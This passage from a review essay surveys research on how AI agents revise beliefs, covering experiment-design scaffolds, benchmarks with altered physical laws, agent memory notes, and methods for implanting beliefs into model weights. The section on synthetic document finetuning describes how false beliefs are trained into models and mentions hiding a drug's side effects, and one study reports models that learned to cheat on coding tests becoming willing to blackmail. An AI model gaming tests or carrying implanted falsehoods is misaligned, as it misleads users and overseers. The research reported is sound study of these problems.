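The percentages describe how many traces contained each pattern, so agents didn't necessarily ignore 68% of their evidence. Ignoring a result may also be harmless. Agents did so most often, in 82% of traces, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where they often succeeded, and least often, in 60%, in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Similarly, the 26% figure doesn't mean that agents resisted refutation in the other 74% of traces, since some of those may have contained no refutation. Gogleva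 and colleagues could compare each trace with a full list of rival hypotheses and their predictions, but this wasn't possible in the audit. The audit therefore shows that these failures are widespread, but not which step causes them.

### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

An agent can miss even an observation that needs no interpretation. Wang, Leong and colleagues' *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent looking for a knife may receive a description of a table with a knife on it, then search elsewhere after writing that it still needs to find a knife.

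Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of this kind from agents that had trained on the tasks. To measure an agent's belief, they asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the model's scores for the two possible first words of its answer:

A = y × [(score for yes − score for no) − the same difference with no history].

Here y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. When A is positive, the agent leans towards the true answer. Subtracting the score without any history removes a general preference for "yes" or "no".

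Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it acted, but before it saw the result, its belief leaned strongly towards a false answer. The result then moved the belief only slightly towards the truth, and on average it stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this "belief inertia".

The researchers then added a description of the true state of the environment to the agents' context. The measured belief became correct, and the agents succeeded at many more of the tasks, so they could act well once they had the right information in a usable form. But the experiment doesn't show that changing the belief restored performance, because the added text also gave the agents a fresh and perhaps fuller description of their surroundings.

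Wang and colleagues had agents write down the expected result of each action, compare it with the observation and then update a written summary of the environment. With DeepSeek V3.2, this raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 47.6% to 49.8%. Telling the model to reflect several times used more text but gave 46.3%. Training models with the procedure produced larger gains. One model with 3 billion weights improved from 53% to 71% success on new tasks in a science simulation. However, the model wrote its "expected" result with the observation already in its context, so this was not a real prediction.

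### Whether better software around the model can help

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The scaffold can also prompt the model to plan, keep notes or check its work. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds alone can't fix the way agents reason. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, while the language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%.

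That comparison covers only two simple scaffolds. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, and the other uses a structured format for the requests. Neither scaffold keeps a list of hypotheses or compares their predictions, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds that do.

The choice between these two formats could matter a lot for a particular model and task. GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the tasks on building catalyst surfaces with the single stream and all of them with the structured format. It made formatting errors in 41% of its traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the single stream on the easier spectra tasks (42% against 25%) but worse on the easier molecular simulations (53% against 80%). The statistical model gives each format one overall effect, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

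Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help in routine tasks, but in tasks such as identifying ions or working out molecular structures, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. This is better evidence that extra context helps only to a limited extent, though giving agents part of a solution is different from giving them a procedure for testing hypotheses.

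*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a scaffold around such a procedure. The scaffold keeps several competing hypotheses, each written as a structural causal model, which sets out what influences what and gives equations for the effects. The agent chooses an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results, and records each prediction before seeing the result. It then revises the hypotheses that failed and checks the new versions against all earlier evidence. Because the hypotheses contain equations, they give definite predictions, which the models in the gene experiments struggled to make.

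Zhao and colleagues compared EvoSCM with other scaffolds using the same language model, basic agent and number of experiments. On 45 simulated gene networks, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the whole network correctly 77% of the time with EvoSCM and 19% with the basic agent. The best of four other methods reached 34%.

Tests in simulated worlds with altered physical laws measured how much each part of EvoSCM contributed, scoring the agent on how well it explained what it found. GPT-5.5 scored 52% with the basic agent and 75% with EvoSCM. Keeping only one hypothesis lowered EvoSCM's score to 63%, replacing the causal models with hypotheses in ordinary prose lowered it to 48%, and choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47%. Explicit hypotheses therefore gave no advantage over the basic agent unless they also guided the choice of experiments.

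In the same worlds, the basic agent scored 40% with GPT-5.4 and 52% with GPT-5.5, while adding EvoSCM to GPT-5.4 raised the score to 65%. The scaffold thus helped more than the newer model did. The audit compared different scaffolds on different tasks, so the two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues held the number of experiments constant but not the amount of reasoning, so some of EvoSCM's gain may come from extra computation. All their tests were simulations, where experiments are easy to run and the correct answer is available for comparison.

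*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an AI agent registers each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as reliable. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below. A permanent log records every change, so a person can see which evidence changed each probability.

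Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. On one question, they compared three runs with the protocol and three with an ordinary planning agent, all using GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of the steps they counted on tests and none on explicit belief updates, while the agent with the protocol regularly went from evidence to an updated belief. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because the protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs and each use that changes a belief counts as an update. The comparison shows that the protocol makes reasoning easier to inspect, but doesn't measure whether the conclusions are more accurate.

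The logs show agents changing their minds. In one run, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a 50% probability and lowered it to 14% after testing. But across all three research questions, no hypothesis that started above 70% was refuted. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. It is unclear from the log which happened, because the same agent proposes the hypotheses, chooses the tests and certifies the evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a separate agent review the evidence, or a program where the test allows it.

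How well an agent uses the protocol also depends on its language model. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and either judged each one or set it aside for a stated reason. GPT-4.1 proposed an average of four. In one of its three runs, it registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached any of the results as evidence.

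## Learning laws that contradict what the model was taught

A language model learns in training that gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to 25%. Suppose gravity in a simulated world weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead, so doubling the distance cuts the force only to 35%. In that world the model starts with a false belief that only an experiment can correct. The world's designer knows the true law, so researchers can check whether the model finds it.

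In the previous section, the simulated organisms' genes had made-up names so that the model could not rely on biology it remembered. Worlds with altered laws instead use familiar things, such as falling balls, so that what the model remembers will mislead it.

### Changing the laws of physics

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 textbook laws, including those for gravity, springs and radioactive decay. They changed an exponent or an operation in each formula, then changed the formula again to make harder versions, giving 108 new laws. The agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the resulting force. In other tasks, the law is part of a larger system, so the agent may see only how an object moves and have to infer the force. An answer is correct if the formula has the right form, whatever value it gives the physical constant.

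Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5 found 73% of the laws, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65%, DeepSeek-R1 40% and GPT-4.1 only 5%. GPT-5's success rate fell from 92% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. The harder laws differ more from the textbook versions and are also more complicated, so this drop doesn't show how much the old belief contributed to it.

Letting agents run code helped weak models and slightly hurt most strong ones. GPT-4.1 rose to 16%, while GPT-5 fell to 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48% to 38%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the code to fit a formula that was close enough and then stopped looking for a better one, though their evidence is only a correlation.

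*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 stranger worlds. Some contain invisible particles, and in one the force between particles periodically reverses. The agent is told that the laws "may differ from those in our own" universe. It places particles, sets them moving and receives noisy measurements of their paths. It must then submit a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. To pass, the program's normalised error must be below 10%, and another language model, using an expert's marking guide, must score the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

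Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. No other model passed more than 9% in five attempts, and four of the 11 passed none. The two leading models did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, whereas the choices of the agents in the gene experiments were barely better than random.

GPT-5.5 predicted paths more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but explained them slightly less well. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. Claude's explanations improved up to 16 rounds, the limit Wiemann and colleagues set for this comparison. They think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on one law early and then adjust the numbers in it. An agent that does this can predict well while still holding a false belief about why things move.

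### Taking prior knowledge away

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos et al., 2025) keeps the real laws of physics and varies how much the model is told about each problem. In each of 97 physics problems, an agent can run up to 100 experiments to find the equation that relates the quantities it can set to one it can observe. At the first level, the agent reads a full description of the situation and could in principle derive the equation without any experiments. Later levels remove the description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that "m" for mass becomes a neutral label. The table shows the share of problems each model solved.

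| What the agent receives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation, meanings and names | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Meanings and names | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Names only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Neutral labels | 31% | 28% | 12% |

About half of the success at the first level therefore depended on information that agents couldn't make up for with experiments. They tried to compensate by running more of them. In the problems it solved, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments with full information and 20 with neutral labels. But for problems with ten or more variables, o4-mini and Gemini succeeded only with the full description.

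However, a model solved some problems with less information but failed them with more. The extra knowledge may have misled the model, but chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern. PhysGym can't show which explanation is right, because the knowledge it removes is true.

### Recognising a new law and inventing one

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) made a more direct comparison by giving nine models the same tasks with original and altered versions of 20 laws from the history of science. Given four observations, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the exact original law in 67% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65%. All nine models scored 0% when the law was altered. Even when agents could choose their own experiments, with no fixed limit on the number, the top model recovered only 1.7% of the altered laws.

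The results suggest that the strongest models fail to learn an altered law because they can't come up with it themselves. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. In another version of the task, the agent received a formula containing both laws and had to work out which one was in force. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered law in 97% of attempts and the original in 98%, and GPT-5.5 scored 95% on both. These models readily gave up the textbook law once they could see the alternative. Finding it unaided may be hard because four observations can fit many formulas.

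Weaker models seem to favour the laws they were taught. GPT-5.6 Luna identified 90% of the original laws but only 40% of the altered ones when both were available.

In Bayesian terms, the strong models' problem is that the truth is missing from their list of hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh a small set of candidate laws and checks how well the best one predicts new results. If the error is too large, a language model proposes new candidates. This gives a learner with a misspecified model the outside check it would otherwise lack, but the system succeeds only if the language model eventually proposes a law close to the truth.

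Agents also sometimes keep hypotheses that they have good reason to drop. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 16% of them, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but didn't revise its belief. In 25%, it made claims that its own data didn't support.

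Yu and colleagues then added a scaffold that records the evidence for and against every hypothesis, compares four candidates whenever the agent proposes a law, and makes the agent review the whole record before submitting an answer. Failures to revise fell to 9.5% of runs, and the share of laws found rose from 47% to 61%. Removing the belief updates lowered that share by 3 percentage points, and removing the comparison of candidates after the other parts were already gone lowered it by 7. This fits the SciGame results, since considering more alternatives helped more than keeping better track of the existing ones. However, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that models often generate a better law than the one they select.

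### Noticing that something is wrong

In all of these tests, the agent is told that there is a law to find. Outside a test, there may be no one who knows that a belief needs correcting. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes both this hint and the task. Its framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it to "explore freely and report what you learn".

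The room has 15 versions, called scenes. One follows ordinary physics as a control, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one scene heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another the green ball copies the red ball's launch 12 seconds later. The model can push, throw, hold and release objects, wait, and build tools such as a pendulum. It has up to 100 turns and keeps notes. Its final report may include only explanations already in those notes.

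GPT-6.1 Sol judges each report twice, first on whether the law is correct, including which objects it affects and under what conditions, and then on whether the recorded experiments justify every claim at the stated level of certainty. A report counts as a discovery if it passes both checks.

GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported its claims in 41 of the 42 reports, but only 8 reports stated the full law. In one scene, it showed that two red balls attract each other but did not find how the force depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 7 runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. A single unsupported claim fails a report, so Claude Opus 5 may still have tested some of its ideas. Yang and colleagues did not have human graders check the judge, which comes from the same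 company as GPT-6 Astra, the only model that succeeded.

Some models saw the crucial evidence but did not change their plans. In one scene, a hidden force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object stops that force for ten seconds. When the red ball began moving by itself, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball restart in a similar way but continued with its plan, and it ended its runs after only 11 turns on average.

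Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Law correct | Claims supported | Both | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Task and clue given | 31.0% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 31 |
| No tool building | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% | 39 |
| Limit of 500 turns | 14.3% | 100% | 14.3% | 41 |

In the second condition, the instructions said that the laws might differ from ordinary physics, asked the model to identify any changes and gave a clue specific to the scene. The number of runs with a discovery rose from 7 to 12, and the model needed fewer turns. With only 42 runs in each condition, the increase in discoveries could be due to chance. The larger turn limit didn't help because the model still stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions unresolved.

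### Two explanations for a change of colour

In ordinary physics, a collision doesn't change a ball's colour. In one LongChang scene, however, GPT-6 Astra saw a red ball and a blue ball change colours when they collided, then change back when they collided again. The balls might have exchanged colours, or each collision might have turned every red ball blue and every blue ball red. Both explanations predict the same result however often the red-blue collision is repeated, so the model needed a different test to learn the correct law.

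GPT-6 Astra therefore made two red balls collide. Both should stay red if balls exchange colours, or turn blue if each ball flips its colour. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

An agent that looks for altered laws may also report ones that don't exist. Each model explored the ordinary room three times, and the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports for claiming a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each had all three reports rejected, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had none rejected. DeepSeek Flash, for example, saw a ball travel further on a grey tile after equal pushes and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so the result could be explained by a difference in starting speed, which starting the ball from rest each time would have removed.

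GPT-6 Astra's success also depended on how simple the altered law was. Yang and colleagues designed three harder scenes based on two it had solved, for example by combining the pausing northward force with the green ball's delayed copying. GPT-6 Astra worked out part of what was happening in these scenes but never found a complete law.

### Why models do better in unfamiliar games

Models have improved quickly at another kind of unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and how to win by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on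 one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

LongChang didn't include either of these models, so newer models might do better there too. The tasks also differ in ways that matter for correcting beliefs.

A game has a goal, even if the agent has to discover it. An agent with a false belief about the rules gets stuck, which is feedback. In LongChang, by contrast, a false belief has no consequences for the agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash could ignore the red ball's strange motion because none of its plans depended on understanding it.

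An unfamiliar game also makes it obvious that there are rules to learn, and training has given the model few firm beliefs about them. LongChang's room appears to follow ordinary physics, so the model has to notice that its observations conflict with its beliefs before it can resolve the conflict.

Finally, an agent can win a game with a rough idea of the rules, whereas LongChang requires it to state the law in full, with its conditions and supporting evidence. This requirement may explain more of the gap than the missing hint. When GPT-6 Astra had both a task and a clue, it still failed in 71% of runs, almost always because its law was wrong or incomplete. Researchers could test this explanation by giving LongChang's agents a goal that depends on the altered law, such as making the green ball land on a particular tile, and scoring only whether they reach it.

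## Keeping a correction in memory or in the model's weights

Suppose a user tells a coding agent on Monday that the company has renamed its main database. The agent uses the new name for the rest of the session, because the user's message is in its context. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty context and the same weights, so the agent goes back to the old name.

Developers can keep the correction by letting the agent save notes and reread them in later sessions, or by changing the weights so that the model gives the new answer without a reminder. Both methods preserve mistakes as effectively as they preserve corrections.

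### Notes from thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents alone for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with twelve blocks, a rock, a ring and a high point called the Spire. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.7 and had no task, only a suggestion to be curious. Every hour, the software cleared each agent's context and reset the objects' positions, but it kept the files where the agent logged events and wrote down what it had learned about the island. The weights never changed, so an agent could keep what it learned from one hour to the next only in those files.

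Afterwards, these agents and 13 fresh ones with empty notes each had an hour for each of four tasks.

| Task | Agents with notes | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
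| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores overall | Similar scores overall |

Notes helped with the first three tasks. In the fourth, two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any fresh agent's tower.

Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this belief from a copy of the agent's files and ran both versions five times. The agent's tallest-tower score was significantly higher without the note. Agent 2 had written down its discovery that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. When that note was deleted, the agent built two towers on average instead of six.

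A true note in an agent's memory can still make it do worse at some tasks. Agent 1 had a note that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. When the researchers deleted the note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. But in the other task it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

Agent 7's note resembles a greedy learner's pessimistic belief about an option it never tries, because an agent that avoids placing blocks rarely sees placing work. Agent 9 had recorded a similar falsehood, that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. The difference was one more attempt, which nothing in the agents' memory system prompted. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

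### Making a note earn its place

*EvoBelief* is a memory system designed to prevent this kind of error. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a store of beliefs that starts empty and sits outside the language model, whose weights stay fixed. A belief enters the store and leaves it as follows:

1. The model predicts the result of an action. If the real result differs, or if an unanswered question would affect the next decision, the system forms a hypothesis. It may keep several rival explanations.
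2. It writes each hypothesis as "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". This can be tested by setting up C, doing A and looking for Y.
3. Evidence comes from ordinary work or from an experiment whose criteria the system fixes in advance. Each result goes into a permanent log as support, a counterexample or inconclusive. Software errors don't count, and neither does the agent's own summary of what happened.
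4. The hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide actions only after it has support from at least two different objects in two different episodes. The event that suggested it is never enough, so validation has to wait for an independent later occurrence.
5. A counterexample narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its power over decisions, and after repeated counterexamples with no support left, the system retires it.

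In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, an agent learned from a task with a loaf of bread that the fridge cools an object only if the agent is standing at the open fridge. A task with a lettuce confirmed this two episodes later. When the agent next had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. Without learned rules, the same agent tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened and was still stuck after 50 decisions.

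Over 134 tasks, the rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 43% to 66% and GPT-5.4's from 45% to 76%. Haiku gained less from the rules (57% to 69%) when it could also look up raw records of past actions both with and without them, so ordinary memory provides some of the same benefit.

EvoBelief can also drop a belief that is no longer true. In one game, only one of three keys opened a door, and halfway through the 40 episodes the working key changed without notice. EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it in one version of the game, and 78% and 82% in another. Without learned rules, it solved almost none. When Wang and colleagues removed the deliberate experiments, the crucial rules never had enough independent support to take effect.

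The rule about the old key failed as soon as the agent relied on it, so it was easy to correct. A rule that an action doesn't work is harder to overturn, because the agent stops trying the action. EvoBelief also runs an experiment only if no accepted rule answers the question. Two failed attempts at placing blocks, both with the same poor technique, might have turned agent 7's note into a rule.

Two confirmations are also weak evidence in a noisy environment. If each is twice as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, together they raise a probability of 50% only to 80%. Wang and colleagues accept that unpredictable environments would need statistical tests instead of counts.

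### Old findings as the new starting point

AutoDiscovery, a program that searches datasets for interesting patterns, doesn't use its earlier findings when it evaluates a new hypothesis. It proposes a hypothesis, has a language model estimate how likely it is, tests it on the data, and then has the model estimate again given the result. If the model's belief changes a lot, the program counts the result as a surprise, and it uses surprises to decide where to search next. But the first estimate for each hypothesis always comes from the model's fixed knowledge. After finding that richer households save more, the program may therefore count it as another surprise that households with higher incomes have larger savings.

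In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts to look at such surprises alongside the most similar earlier findings. The experts judged that the earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

The researchers then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its first estimate. In searches of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. The model anticipated more than half of the original surprises, but the earlier findings sometimes misled it and caused new ones. Showing it the whole record worked slightly less well than showing it a selection.

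Better estimates alone did not lead to better searches. When Agarwal and colleagues only rewarded the program for surprises measured against the updated beliefs, it found no more of them. The number rose by 31% only when they also made the program skip hypotheses that earlier findings had already provided evidence about and favour those least like anything it had tested.

### Training a model on invented documents

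If a correction is trained into the weights, the model doesn't have to find the right note when it needs it. In synthetic document finetuning, developers describe a world in which a claim is true and have a language model write thousands of documents from that world, such as news stories, textbook pages and academic papers. They then train the target model to predict this text, much as it learned from real text in its original training.

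Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each claim took 40,000 documents, which cost about $80 to generate. The researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The study mainly examined how deeply the model believed what it had learned. One claim it had learned was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used the claim in related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.

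The researchers then challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

Finally, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. In a stricter version, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched for any signal that would separate the two. They included the true claims so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from invented documents.

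| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Never |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
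| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often broke | Yes |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For more plausible claims, extra thinking didn't help. A version of Qwen3 trained on the cake claim recalled that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F. A probe's success doesn't prove that a model disbelieves an implanted claim, because the model could represent the claim differently for other reasons. For instance, the invented documents used more words that express surprise than normal text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

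The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false claim, as Bayes' rule would suggest. Plausible claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while further documents continued to help with the most absurd ones.

Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that take less computation. A persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the model apply the claim in related tasks, but the model often stopped asserting it under pressure. AlphaEdit, which finds the weights that link a subject to a fact and rewrites them, did poorly throughout.

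### A changed answer and a changed belief

This training procedure does not check whether the documents are true. A developer could use it to correct a model's outdated belief about a drug's side effects, but a manufacturer could also use it to hide those side effects. Whether the model's new belief is justified depends on the evidence that convinced the person who commissioned the documents.

A company that tries to correct a rumour by training its model on articles that debunk it could instead teach the model that the rumour is true. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with repeated warnings that the story was false. The models then answered a broad range of questions as if he had won. Given the same documents in context instead, they recognised the story as false.

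Direct questions are a poor test of what such training has done. Slocum and colleagues compared training on varied documents with training on paraphrases of a single description. Both methods did about equally well on direct questions, but the paraphrases had much less effect on related tasks. A developer who only asked the model for the baking temperature would have missed this difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied a method that combines context and weights. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on invented documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they put its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there as something it already knew. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

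On simple questions about new facts, this belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when users pushed back, the trained model abandoned a fact more easily than models trained on documents about that one fact. It kept more of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact tends to damage. The fact also stays in the prompt, so a developer can change or delete it without retraining.

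Sutradhar and Roger warn that a high belief rate may not mean the model believes the fact. They raised the rate further by rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the prompt, but this might have taught it only to leave out the source. They therefore also measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" showed up in its internal activity. These words were prominent when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more prominent than for a true one, which suggests that it was not internally treating the claim as false.

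A model can also pass the tests of belief depth and still not behave as the belief would predict. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) builds on an earlier finding about models that learn to cheat on coding tests, for example by ending the program before the test runs. Such models often become willing to do other harmful things, such as blackmail, but a prompt during training that calls the cheating acceptable largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to put the idea that cheating is acceptable into the weights beforehand by training the model on 56,000 invented documents. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

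If the model had absorbed the idea in the documents, learning to cheat should have done little further harm. Instead, its scores for harmful behaviour (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) were higher than those of models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The prompt still worked. In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did affect how the model turned out after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method is better at adding a new association than at overriding an old one. That is a problem for correction, which usually means overriding something. However, their claim was about what is acceptable, and beliefs about facts may behave differently.

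*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes more generally that researchers have to check for an implanted belief with the same methods they would use on any other belief, and that they face the same doubts about whether the model is playing a role or would answer differently in another context.

### What else should change

Even if a developer manages to change one belief, it is often unclear which others should change with it. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and no accepted theory determines how probable the model should consider each option. Similarly, learning that a newly discovered animal has a backbone should affect a model's estimate of how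 likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

The right answer also depends on what the model believed before and on where the new claim came from. An edit usually includes only the claim, such as "The Space Needle is in London," and an instruction to make it more probable, whereas a person who heard that claim could ask who says so.

To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small language model on sentences about people and places, in which some properties made others more likely. For example, a person's university affected their probable occupation. They gave the same sentences to a Bayesian program, then changed one fact in both and compared the results.

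The language model learned the new fact every time. But when that fact should have changed another answer, the model was right only 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edit. For example, after an edit changed which university a woman had attended, her most likely occupation should have become politician, but the model still answered Hollywood producer. It also didn't reliably accept the statement that the new fact "is true". The model had only 83 million weights and had never properly learned what words like "not" and "or" mean, so a larger one might do better.

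Later tests on larger models found similar gaps. *SUIT* (2025) compares three direct-editing methods on 100 changes to facts about well-known subjects. The edits carried over to logically implied facts only 19 to 26% of the time. The methods also scored only 22 to 60% on keeping other facts about the same subject unchanged.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that direct edits often only link two words. They edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Asked to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is not, the model also answered "English". It gave the same answer after an edit stating that her mother tongue was not English. All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated questions of this kind.

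Part of that failure may come from how models handle negation rather than from editing. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent unedited models repeat the original answer to a negated question in 37 to 71% of cases. They may answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. But Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new claim was true or false, which involves no negation, and all nine editing methods did much worse on that question than on the usual test.

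Synthetic documents avoid some of these difficulties because they can spell out the consequences of a claim. For example, if the claim is that gravity follows a different law, the documents can specify whether the year has become shorter or something else has kept it the same length. Their writers have to decide what follows from the correction, and any mistakes they make go into the weights too.

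Most of these experiments also replaced a true belief with a false one, because researchers can easily find facts that a model already knows. Hase and colleagues point to earlier evidence that implanting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's own mistake. Success rates from these tests may therefore overstate how well the methods would correct a real error.

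## Training on test results and observed outcomes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates its own answers and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. The verifier might compare a number with an answer key or run tests on a piece of code. Training then makes the answers marked right more probable. If the marks are accurate, this can correct a false belief in the weights without anyone writing out the truth for the model to copy. Training on invented documents, by contrast, requires the developer to decide in advance what the model should believe.

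### How marks change the weights

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break down a widely used training algorithm called GRPO into four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks. This gives each answer's advantage.
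4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none of them, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

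### How verifier errors affect learning
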